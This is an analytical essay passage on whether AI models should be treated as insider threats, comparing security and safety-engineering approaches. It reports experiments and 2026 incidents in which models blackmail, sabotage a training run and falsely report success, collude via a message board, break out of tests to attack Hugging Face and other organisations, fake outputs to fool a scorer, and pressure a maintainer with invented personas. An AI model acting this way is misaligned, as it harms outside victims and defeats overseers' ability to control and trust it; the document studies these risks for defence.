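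The models may also have realised that they were in a test. When the researchers asked them to consider this before acting, the models behaved better in runs where they suspected a test than in those where they took the situation as real. Salib concludes that they might behave worse in real companies. That is possible, but even the models that took the laboratory scenario as real were responding to one written to provoke them.

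Later models mostly pass the original tests. In May 2026 heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score. Other companies' models have improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, describes an outside replication in which every model refused to send files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or gave hedged answers that were heading toward a refusal when they reached the length limit. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios, since developers and their models have had a year to become familiar with the original ones.

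In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional research project whose leader wants to train away the parts of an AI model associated with introspection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the project's main research agent. It has objected twice on the grounds of the model's welfare, and the leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post. Gemini discovers that the training program will load a file from a local cache without checking it against the approved version. It puts a file full of zeros there, so the program runs for three hours without making the intended change, and Gemini reports that everything went well. It admits what it did only when the leader asks directly whether the run used the approved file.

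Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once. Ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs, though all of them sometimes stopped or altered the work without permission and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures because they developed the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

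This evidence supports a modest version of the insider view. Trusted models can use legitimate access against the people who granted it, without an outsider's help, and some will conceal it. That is enough reason to plan for it. But to decide how much to spend on the plan, employers need to know how often models behave this way in ordinary work, and experiments designed to find failures can't measure that.

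### From experiments to company policy

The insider comparison spread to official lists and boardrooms within about eighteen months. In December 2025 OWASP published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents, with "rogue agents" as the tenth. In the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", citing a "meltdown" at the software company Replit as an example.

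Governments have a particular reason to be interested because AI models now work on classified American military networks. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) points out that the official American definition of an insider threat covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An AI model could therefore meet most of the definition without anyone having to decide whether it has intentions. However, most of the rules apply to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency could follow them all and never examine a model that reads the same files as its cleared staff. The paper recommends testing models for the specific job, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would still work if both testing and monitoring failed.

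In June 2026 Google DeepMind called untrusted AI agents "potential insider threats" in a new security framework (Rowe, 2026, *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'*). In August, Schuett's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) applied the comparison to an accidental intrusion by OpenAI's software in July. A growing body of research studies how to limit the harm an untrusted model can do while it works.

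Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, brought this view to a wider audience in November, when he told an event at the Commonwealth Bank in Sydney that companies should "treat some of these models as insider risk". Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that he wanted every agent and model to have an identity, permissions and an audit trail, as an employee does. Giving a program its own permissions departs from Anderson's 1972 rule, which gave a program no access beyond its user's.

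### One more account, or an agent with its own aims

People who call an AI model an insider can mean two things. Some mean that the model is one more account to manage. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published a month before the Sydney event, Nadella (2026) asks companies to treat models as insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He explicitly sets aside alignment. Neely compares a model to a brilliant analyst at a bank who still doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account. A security engineer could accept all of this without believing that models have motives.

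Others who call the AI system an insider threat mean that it may pursue aims nobody gave it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as one with no external adversary, in which training has left the agent with a slightly wrong goal. The survey compares the agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a distorted version of the organisation's purpose. Such an employee is loyal, passes every audit and does good work until an unusual situation reveals the distortion.

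OWASP's entry on rogue agents groups compromised agents with those that go wrong without an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned", and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes them as "drifting or being compromised". A compromised agent works for an outsider, so the human-attacker view already covers it.

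Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, argues for dropping this kind of distinction. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he notes that the same monitoring can catch a user who misuses an AI and an AI that misbehaves on its own. Looking for a model that is waiting to change its behaviour is much like looking for one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. He would rather ask whether a group of people and AIs is trying to seize power illegitimately, whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

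For detection this is largely right, but the two cases need different responses. If a fraudster's email has hijacked the building firm's assistant, the firm can delete the email, block the sender and keep using the assistant. If the assistant misbehaved because of how its maker trained it, the firm can't fix the problem by blocking a sender, and the same fault is present wherever that model is used.

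### Which controls carry over

Limits on access carry over best to AI systems, because they depend on what an insider can reach rather than on what the insider is. Nadella wants these controls to sit outside the model, and cites the 1970s principle behind the reference monitor. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to have more access than people, since organisations use AI because it can process so much material. They also warn that access tends to grow. Employees keep old permissions when they change jobs, and an AI system might persuade a manager that it needs new ones to finish its work.

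Audit trails are also useful for AI agents, provided the agent can't write them. Gemini's positive report about the training run was of little use as a record, but an independent log would have shown who created the file of zeros. Comparing that file with the approved version would have caught it before the run, and Anderson recommended the same kind of check for operating systems in 1980. His other method, looking for departures from normal use, is less promising. He warned that nobody can detect activity at unusual times if a user normally works at any hour of any day, as many AI agents do.

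Separation of duties works less well when the separate roles are filled by copies of one model, because the copies share the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Suppose that one clerk in 100 would approve a fraudulent payment, and that a payment needs two approvals. If the clerks are independent, both will be dishonest in one case out of 10,000. If two copies of a model replace them, and there is one chance in 100 that training left the model willing to approve the fraud, the chance that both copies are willing is still one in 100, so the second approval adds nothing. A firm with 1,000 clerks would have about ten dishonest ones, while a firm with 1,000 copies would probably have none but would face a one in 100 chance that all of them were dishonest.

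Real copies are less uniform than this, because a model can respond differently each time it faces the same situation. In the pipeline scenario, GPT-5.5 interfered in 7 of 20 runs. Gemini's 19 of 20 is closer to the worrying case, although it comes from a single scenario.

Nadella's answer is to use a variety of models, so that no model checks its own work or is the only one an important result depends on. This helps if different companies' models fail in different ways. There is some evidence that they do. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude models asked to grade transcripts often gave false grades to protect refusals they approved of, while other companies' models did this much less. But the prompts Lynch developed to make Claude blackmail Kyle also worked on competing models. According to heise, Anthropic has blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and other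 companies' models have probably learned from much of the same text.

Vetting has no direct equivalent for AI models, although Martin and Mercer suggest some loose ones. A developer's published description of a model can serve as its CV, and its training data can stand in for the company it has kept. A model is easier to vet than a person in that a tester can tempt it a thousand times, wiping its memory after each attempt, and what she learns about one copy applies to the rest. But the model may recognise the test and behave well for that reason, although Gemini failed one test while openly suspecting that it was being tested. The *Systematic Survey* goes further and claims that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, but only because it defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests. Vetting also has to be repeated whenever the supplier upgrades the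 model, because an upgrade is like replacing the whole staff at once.

Of the defenses against insiders, deterrence fits AI worst, because a model has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose, as a clerk tempted to steal does. Martin and Mercer's main proposal for AI is to deter outsiders who might plant or recruit an AI insider, which doesn't address a model that acts on its own. They also ask whether telling a model in its instructions that it is a happy employee who loves its job might make it more trustworthy. Threatening a model may make matters worse, since the prospect of replacement was enough to produce the blackmail in Anthropic's experiment.

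Human insiders can be dangerous at that moment too, which is why the guides tell employers to cut off access when they dismiss somebody. Kyle's company instead let the agent read about its removal and keep its email access until five o'clock. An employer can easily avoid that mistake with an AI agent, and Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. But stopping one copy leaves the others at work with the same flaw. To remove the flaw, a firm has to withdraw every copy, and if those copies have taken over its accounts department, it will have nobody to pay its invoices.

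## The view that security is the wrong template for AI safety

Safety engineers use hazard analysis, which begins with the outcomes people want to avoid, such as a firm having nobody to pay its invoices. They then trace every cause of those outcomes, whether or not anybody meant harm. On the safety-engineering view, AI needs this kind of analysis of the whole system around a model, and computer security is the wrong template because it begins with an opponent.

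### Tolerable risk and broken rules

Engineers often take their definition of safety from *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people drafting technical standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Because some risk always remains, the guide discourages the word "safe" as a label and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

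Designers also have to plan for misuse they can easily predict, including by children. They should remove a hazard by changing the design if they can, add guards if they can't, and rely on instructions last, because guards fail and people ignore instructions.

Computer security, by contrast, counts any violation of the security policy as a breach, even if it harms nobody. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with chatbots that users have tricked into explaining how to build a bomb. Critics say the instructions are too naive to work, so the trick endangers nobody. A security researcher can answer that the user still broke the chatbot's guardrail. Qi and colleagues think research on these tricks is worthwhile partly because the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model.

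Some writers distinguish safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming the world, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) divides the fields by intent instead. If noise on a line corrupts a message, a checksum (a number calculated from the message) will reveal the error. But someone who alters the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a secret key. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem because nobody is attacking. This puts an AI system that works around its supervisors in the same category as noise on the line, although such a system might adapt to get past checks, as an attacker would.

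Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argued that safety is a property of a whole system, never of one component. Her examples include NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs unfolded, they produced a false signal, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still descending. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have saved the craft. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same reasoning to people losing control of AI systems.

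The fraud against the building firm was similar, since every access check worked and the money still went to a thief. Leveson counts financial losses as accidents, so her approach covers the firm's loss as well as injuries. Alignment researchers know her work, and the Alignment Newsletter recommended her book as an overview, though it described the case studies as too detailed for most of its readers.

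### Harm to other people

Khlaaf (2023) argued against threat modelling in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. She argues that because a threat model helps protect a system from its surroundings, it is poorly suited to measuring the harm the system does to them. One of her examples is a program for detecting skin cancer, which may miss cancers in darker-skinned patients if its training data contained too few pictures of darker skin. An engineer could list everyone who might steal or corrupt the program without ever considering those patients.

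Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard, so a threat model can still form part of a larger safety analysis. She also thinks AI developers have borrowed security terms loosely. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which she considers closer to stress testing.

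Khlaaf has a similar complaint about alignment. To an engineer, a statement of what users want from a system is a requirement, and safety concerns the harm the system may do even while meeting it. For example, a driverless car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety rule would forbid it to cross the lane boundary if doing so would force another driver to brake, speed up or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. The example works well against alignment with a passenger's wishes but less well against alignment with human values in general, which include not causing crashes. Khlaaf answers that even well-meant specifications have unexamined consequences.

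She admits that hazard analysis has its own difficulties with machine learning. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but they can't yet produce comparable figures for a learned model, because its design determines how it learns and not what it learns. She proposes narrowing the problem by stating the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general, a developer would assess a language model separately for each use. A model that was acceptable for drafting letters would need a new assessment before it was used to pay invoices.

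### A conscience in the model

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards they would then add. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that these frameworks make the model secure but not the system safe. He writes that safety depends on how much risk society will tolerate, while security depends on a policy written by the system's owner. Safety also covers the people who use the system, whereas security often guards a boundary around a single part. For example, a gun is secure in a safe that only its owner can open, but whether people get shot depends on gun laws and on owners' training and habits. Safety engineers can also stop once the remaining risk is tolerable, but security engineers can't, because their opponents keep adapting.

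The "conscience" of the title is the judgement that developers train into a model so that it refuses harmful requests. Singhal traces it to the people who wrote the training data, ranked the model's answers and drafted its principles. He compares it to a speed bump, which keeps slowing cars after the engineer has left. When people say that a model "went rogue", he thinks they mean that it went past a limit somebody set, in a situation that person had not foreseen. The fallacy is believing that a system is safe because its most visible part has a conscience. A model has only the information it receives, and it can't establish what a user intends or what other software will do with its output. Singhal therefore wants incident reports to record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

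Singhal's contrasts are less sharp than they look. Guide 51 lists cost-effectiveness, the demands on a product and society's values among the things that can determine a tolerable risk. The Pentagon's secrecy rules were older than its computers, so the owner of a machine doesn't always write the policy. Businesses that weigh safeguards against expected losses, as Ware described, also have a point at which they stop adding safeguards. Singhal grants that engineers can build security across a whole system, and the Ware report considered an entire installation.

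Singhal's objection to the frameworks still holds. A developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds, and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. That would be just as worrying if the developer called its method hazard analysis. Singhal accepts that safeguards inside the model are necessary, and he leaves open how well they work.

### The invoice assistant again

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains, analysts first identify possible losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map the controllers of each part of the system, which can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. Finally, they work out how each controller's commands could become unsafe and look for the causes.

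The building firm has already listed the people who might attack its assistant. For a hazard analysis, it lists losses instead. The firm might pay money it doesn't owe, reveal private mail, or fail to pay a supplier, who then can't pay his own staff. None of the attackers on the firm's list would gain from that last loss, and it falls on people outside the firm.

An analyst next maps how instructions and information flow. The owner sets the £500 approval limit, the manager instructs the assistant, the assistant sends requests to the payment software, and the software instructs the bank. Information comes back through the ledger, the person who approves payments and the Friday bank statement. The analyst then considers four ways the command to pay an invoice could be unsafe.

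| How the command is unsafe | Example at the firm |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives it when it shouldn't | It pays a fraudster, or pays for rotten timber |
| The assistant doesn't give it when it should | It mistakes a genuine bill for a fraud and holds it back |
| The timing or order is wrong | It pays before anyone on site has checked the delivery |
| It continues too long or stops too soon | It keeps paying for a crane that the firm has returned |

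The assistant split the bill for rotten timber into four payments, partly because the software checked each payment and not each invoice. Tracing the causes further back, the analyst finds that the approver had gone on holiday without a deputy. The approver also knew the timber was rotten, but the ledger showed an ordinary overdue bill. A fraudulent email could have led to the same four payments, so the analyst adds it to the list.

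The most useful discovery is that the ledger gives the site foreman no way to mark a delivery as disputed. If it did, an assistant that was simply following instructions would leave the bill alone, as a human clerk would. The foreman's note could stop a £450 payment for cracked tiles that a limit on each invoice's total would let through. Somebody working from a list of attackers would have no reason to look for this gap.

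Researchers have begun to use STPA on real AI tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool that performs hazard analyses. The hazards identified include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a description that somebody has tampered with to steer the analysis. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find an agent's hazards and then enforcing limits on where its data can flow, much as Bell and LaPadula did. The paper criticises most earlier research on such limits for concentrating on prompt injection.

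Hazard analysis helps less against a determined attacker, especially when the firm has to decide which causes to spend money on. Suppose an odd page layout makes the assistant misread the account number on one invoice in a million. At 20,000 invoices a year, the firm can expect this once in 50 years. If the mistake costs £24,000, the average loss is £480 a year, which the owner might reasonably tolerate. But a fraudster who discovers the layout will use it on every invoice he sends. Qi and colleagues make the same point about faults in general. STPA doesn't require probabilities, so it could still list the layout as a cause, but the firm would be wrong to rank that cause by how often it happens by accident.

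### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) tries three safety-engineering methods on an AI agent that writes code inside the company developing it. The paper bases a hypothetical, typical company on documents published by real developers, and assumes that the company already has monitoring, human review and restricted permissions.

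Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues found that an order to shut down an agent could arrive too late even when the shutdown command itself works. The person responsible might be waiting for approval, or the warning might be stuck in a queue. They also examined the published policies for missing responsibilities. The policies named someone who could widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it. The researchers caution that companies may have such a person but not have disclosed it.

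The remaining method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find ordinary variations that combine to cause trouble. Over several months, staff might remove alerts that never catch anything, grant more exceptions to the permission rules, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable, but all of them weaken control. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation before its code, and then check that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can do this, and it can happen without the agent deceiving anyone.

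Tests of the model alone would not have revealed these problems. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, and have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. They also point out that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't suit an agent that changes its behaviour to evade monitoring, while STPA needed little adaptation.

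They also could not estimate how likely the failures were. Analysts can break a cyberattack into the steps in Mitre's ATT&CK catalogue and draw on decades of records, but loss of control has no comparable catalogue and no catastrophic cases to count.

### Whose rules define failure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, fits Singhal's description best. He reports that it sets up a research category for a model's "ability and propensity" to undermine the safeguards placed on it. OpenAI both writes the safeguards and decides what counts as undermining them. Meta's framework sounds more like Guide 51, since the company promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta itself decides what is acceptable.

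California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a critical safety incident if a model deceives them, outside a test, to subvert their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law's catastrophic risks include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The legislature therefore decides what is catastrophic, while each developer designs the controls that its model might subvert. Singhal objects that this definition leaves out whoever prompted or configured the model.

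The European Union's AI Act mixes the two approaches. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. This wording assumes a human attacker, and in practice the company that supplies or runs the system decides who is authorised. A model that gets round its own controls isn't a third party. But the same article also requires resilience to errors and faults, and Singhal acknowledges that other parts of the Act cover more than the model itself. Those parts, which define failure by its effect on the public, require competent human oversight of high-risk systems and make providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess risks with society-wide consequences.

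In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards national security and crime, so the government was deciding which failures matter most. Singhal treats the change as an open admission that safety has become security, but the new name is weak evidence of how the institute works. The institute's researchers have also written outlines of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

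Safety engineers have reservations about how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that researchers often test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when tested. They also note that alignment researchers say "threat model" where Guide 51 uses "hazardous event", which means any event that can cause harm. The security term is therefore now used for dangers that involve no attacker.

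Changing the term would not settle who decides what counts as dangerous. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cost billions of dollars, and who would decide. They also point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and so would the risk. British safety regulation offers one solution by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. But someone still has to judge how much avoiding extinction is worth, and a company that wants to release its model is a poor choice for that role.

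### A component that plans

In STPA, a controller often acts unsafely because it misunderstands the situation, so an obvious remedy is to give it better information. That would help an assistant that didn't know the timber was rotten. But an agent determined to clear the ledger could use better information to avoid a control. If it learned that staff read the bank statement only on Fridays, it could make its payments on a Monday. Analysts can add "the agent deliberately avoids the check" to their list of causes, but they then have to work out its next move, as security engineers do with an opponent.

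Tracing a failure to people can also leave a fault in the machine unfixed. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and cut control cables, but the pilot landed the plane. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974 a door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. Leveson uses the case to show what can happen when investigators settle on a convenient human error.

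Singhal would not have stopped at the baggage handler, because he wants to trace responsibility back to the designers. But the designers of an AI model may not know why it behaves as it does, and he accepts that training can produce behaviour that no contributor expected. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure computer code. Its answers then included malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. An investigator could easily name the people who chose the code, but would have to study the model to learn why the code changed its answers on other subjects.

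## Whether there can be an attack with no person behind it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI models they were testing had attacked outsiders' computers. People had set up the tests and switched off some of the safeguards, but nobody had chosen the victims. Computer security's standard lists of adversaries contain only people, so these incidents test how well threat models that assume a human attacker apply to an attack that no person wanted.

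### A break-in to steal test answers

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. The company didn't know which model the agent used, but suggested it might have been a "jailbroken" commercial model (one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions) or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. The company reported the intrusion to the police.

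Both suggestions involved a person who wanted to break in. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and had tried to seal them off from the internet. They got out anyway, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion in its own reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reconstruction at length. The only customer content the models touched was five datasets that seemed to contain material for tests of this kind.

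OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account. Many agents took part, each working on its own test task, and they shared discoveries through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

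In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they attacked to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most already had the correct answer to their task, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

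### Two more tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Their task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open.

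The models responded differently from one another to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that releasing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. It released the software, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target had nothing to do with the test.

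The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the limits of a test, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people online and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had not told the agent to deceive anyone, nor had it told the agent not to.

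| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | The testers | The testers | The testers |
| Who chose the outside targets | The models | The models | The models |
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Whether the models knew the targets were real | Some did | In some runs | Unclear |
| Who first noticed | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in its review | AISI |

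### Facts and words

Many newspapers reported that OpenAI's models had gone rogue, as in the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Ciaran Martin, who directs a network for security leaders at the SANS Institute, a training organisation, rejected the phrase during a panel discussion. He argued that the model had done what it was told and should not have been able to do it (SANS Institute, *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*). He saw a failure of testing and containment, which engineers and managers can fix. OpenAI, however, wrote of agents that can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", and called their behaviour misaligned with the tasks it had given them.

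Much of this disagreement is about words. The panel's own summary of the incident includes the sentence "No human directed any of it." Ciaran Martin was talking about the goal, which came from people, while OpenAI was talking about the targets and methods, which people didn't choose. Similarly, a pupil who breaks into the school office to steal an exam paper is pursuing a goal his teacher set, but few people would say he was following the teacher's instructions.

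OpenAI's extracts from the agents' reasoning help to establish whether the agents had reason to think they were out of bounds. One agent wrote that its task was to attack the test's target, "not external HF", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part, one because it considered what it saw there "clearly unethical". The agents' written reasoning may be incomplete, but they had the information they needed to stop.

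The early security designs assumed that a program runs with its user's authority. The agent that waited for "GO" accepted authority from another program that had no authority to give.

Ciaran Martin's description fits the other two incidents better. Anthropic had told its models to attack and had set no limits on where they could look. It saw no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. As the developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also wrote that Mythos 5 had gone further than was ideal, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

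AISI published the exact instructions it had given the models. Schneier read them and thought the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules, which he calls "genie behavior" (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, 2026). AISI reports that mistaken instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by the intended route, but that agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

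In *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, Adam Shostack, a consultant on threat modelling, objected to the language of the whole discussion. He points out that the model didn't "escape", because it stayed on OpenAI's servers and ran commands elsewhere. Nobody disputes where the model was, but the word could mislead a defender into looking for a runaway copy, when the quickest remedy is to shut off the server the model is running on.

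His other example raised a factual question. Journalists had reported that an agent left notes for "future versions of itself". Shostack thought the notes could just as well be reminders, since a model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and he blamed anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human motives to things that aren't human. OpenAI later found that both readings were partly right. Such notes usually began as one agent's external memory, and then other agents found them and started to reply. An investigator who treated them all as reminders would have missed that agents were using them as a message board. But Shostack's warning does apply to the agents' description of themselves as a "swarm" or "collective". The agents often got in each other's way, and OpenAI did not consider them a coherent intelligence.

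The word "attack" needs a subject, and the choice of subject suggests who is to blame without changing what happened. Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which makes the institute the attacker. Schneier's title attributes the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agent.

Another speaker on the SANS panel, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, placed the Hugging Face incident second in a series of four stages. In the first, models learned to find serious software flaws. The second showed what such a model, with its safeguards off, does to an unsuspecting target. In the third, an adversary deliberately directs such a model, and in the fourth, many people can. Mogull thought the last two stages were still to come. Whether he was right depends on how capable the model has to be, since people had been directing less capable models in real attacks for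 at least a year.

His ranking assumes that human direction makes an attack worse. A fellow panellist, Rob T. Lee, offered a reason for thinking so, which was that nobody had told the models to be quiet, so they were noisy and easy to detect. Joshua Wright, also on the panel, found nothing new in their techniques and thought the models fell well short of the best human attackers. Greenblatt's findings qualify Lee's point, because the agents did try to hide things from the scorer when they thought those things would lower their marks. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked outputs, though all the fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. If a task had depended on hiding from the victim, they might have tried that too without being told to.

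An attack can therefore have nobody behind it, if being behind an attack means wanting it to happen. Somebody still built the models, gave them a goal and left them running. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that threat modellers can no longer assume that intelligent adversaries are always human. OpenAI's technical report draws a narrower lesson, advising organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need "continuous human direction". OpenAI also expects criminals and states to copy the method, and those attacks would have people behind them.

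### What the human-attacker assumption cost

Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that for five days Hugging Face "believed it was under criminal attack". The delay did little further damage at Hugging Face, which had already contained the intrusion, but it did more at OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster.

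That day an alarm about those systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Both companies had been investigating the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its inquiry. Someone looking for a criminal could easily have taken that name to mean that OpenAI was another victim.

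The assumption explains only part of the delay. According to Mishcon de Reya, Hugging Face reportedly did suspect that a leading AI laboratory was involved, because the attack was so sophisticated. OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, and in early July its security staff dealt with an outage that agents had caused, but the leaders of that response didn't understand what the board meant. Shostack blames the number of tests OpenAI was running, which was more than anybody could read.

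A second problem is that playbooks, the plans that tell responders what to do first, rely on guesses about what an intruder wants. Hugging Face rightly checked whether anyone had tampered with its public models and software packages, since a criminal or a spy might value those most, but the intruder was after the answers to a test. Hugging Face also wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the intruder meant to mislead. Wright noticed that the agents kept repeating the same actions, so some of what looked like decoys may have been failed attempts. Mogull advises companies to rewrite their playbooks for swarms of agents because agents, unlike human testers, don't work to a scope and a schedule.

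Anthropic found a related gap in its own planning. A test environment that contains only fictional companies is low-risk if the danger is somebody trying to get in, because there is nothing in it to steal. But an agent inside it could harm people outside, and Anthropic concluded that it needed to change how it models such threats. Khlaaf had made much the same criticism of threat models in general.

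Hugging Face's responders wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse the intruder's commands, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company explained that the safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker, because both submit the same material. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The intruder was a set of commercial models and prototypes whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced.

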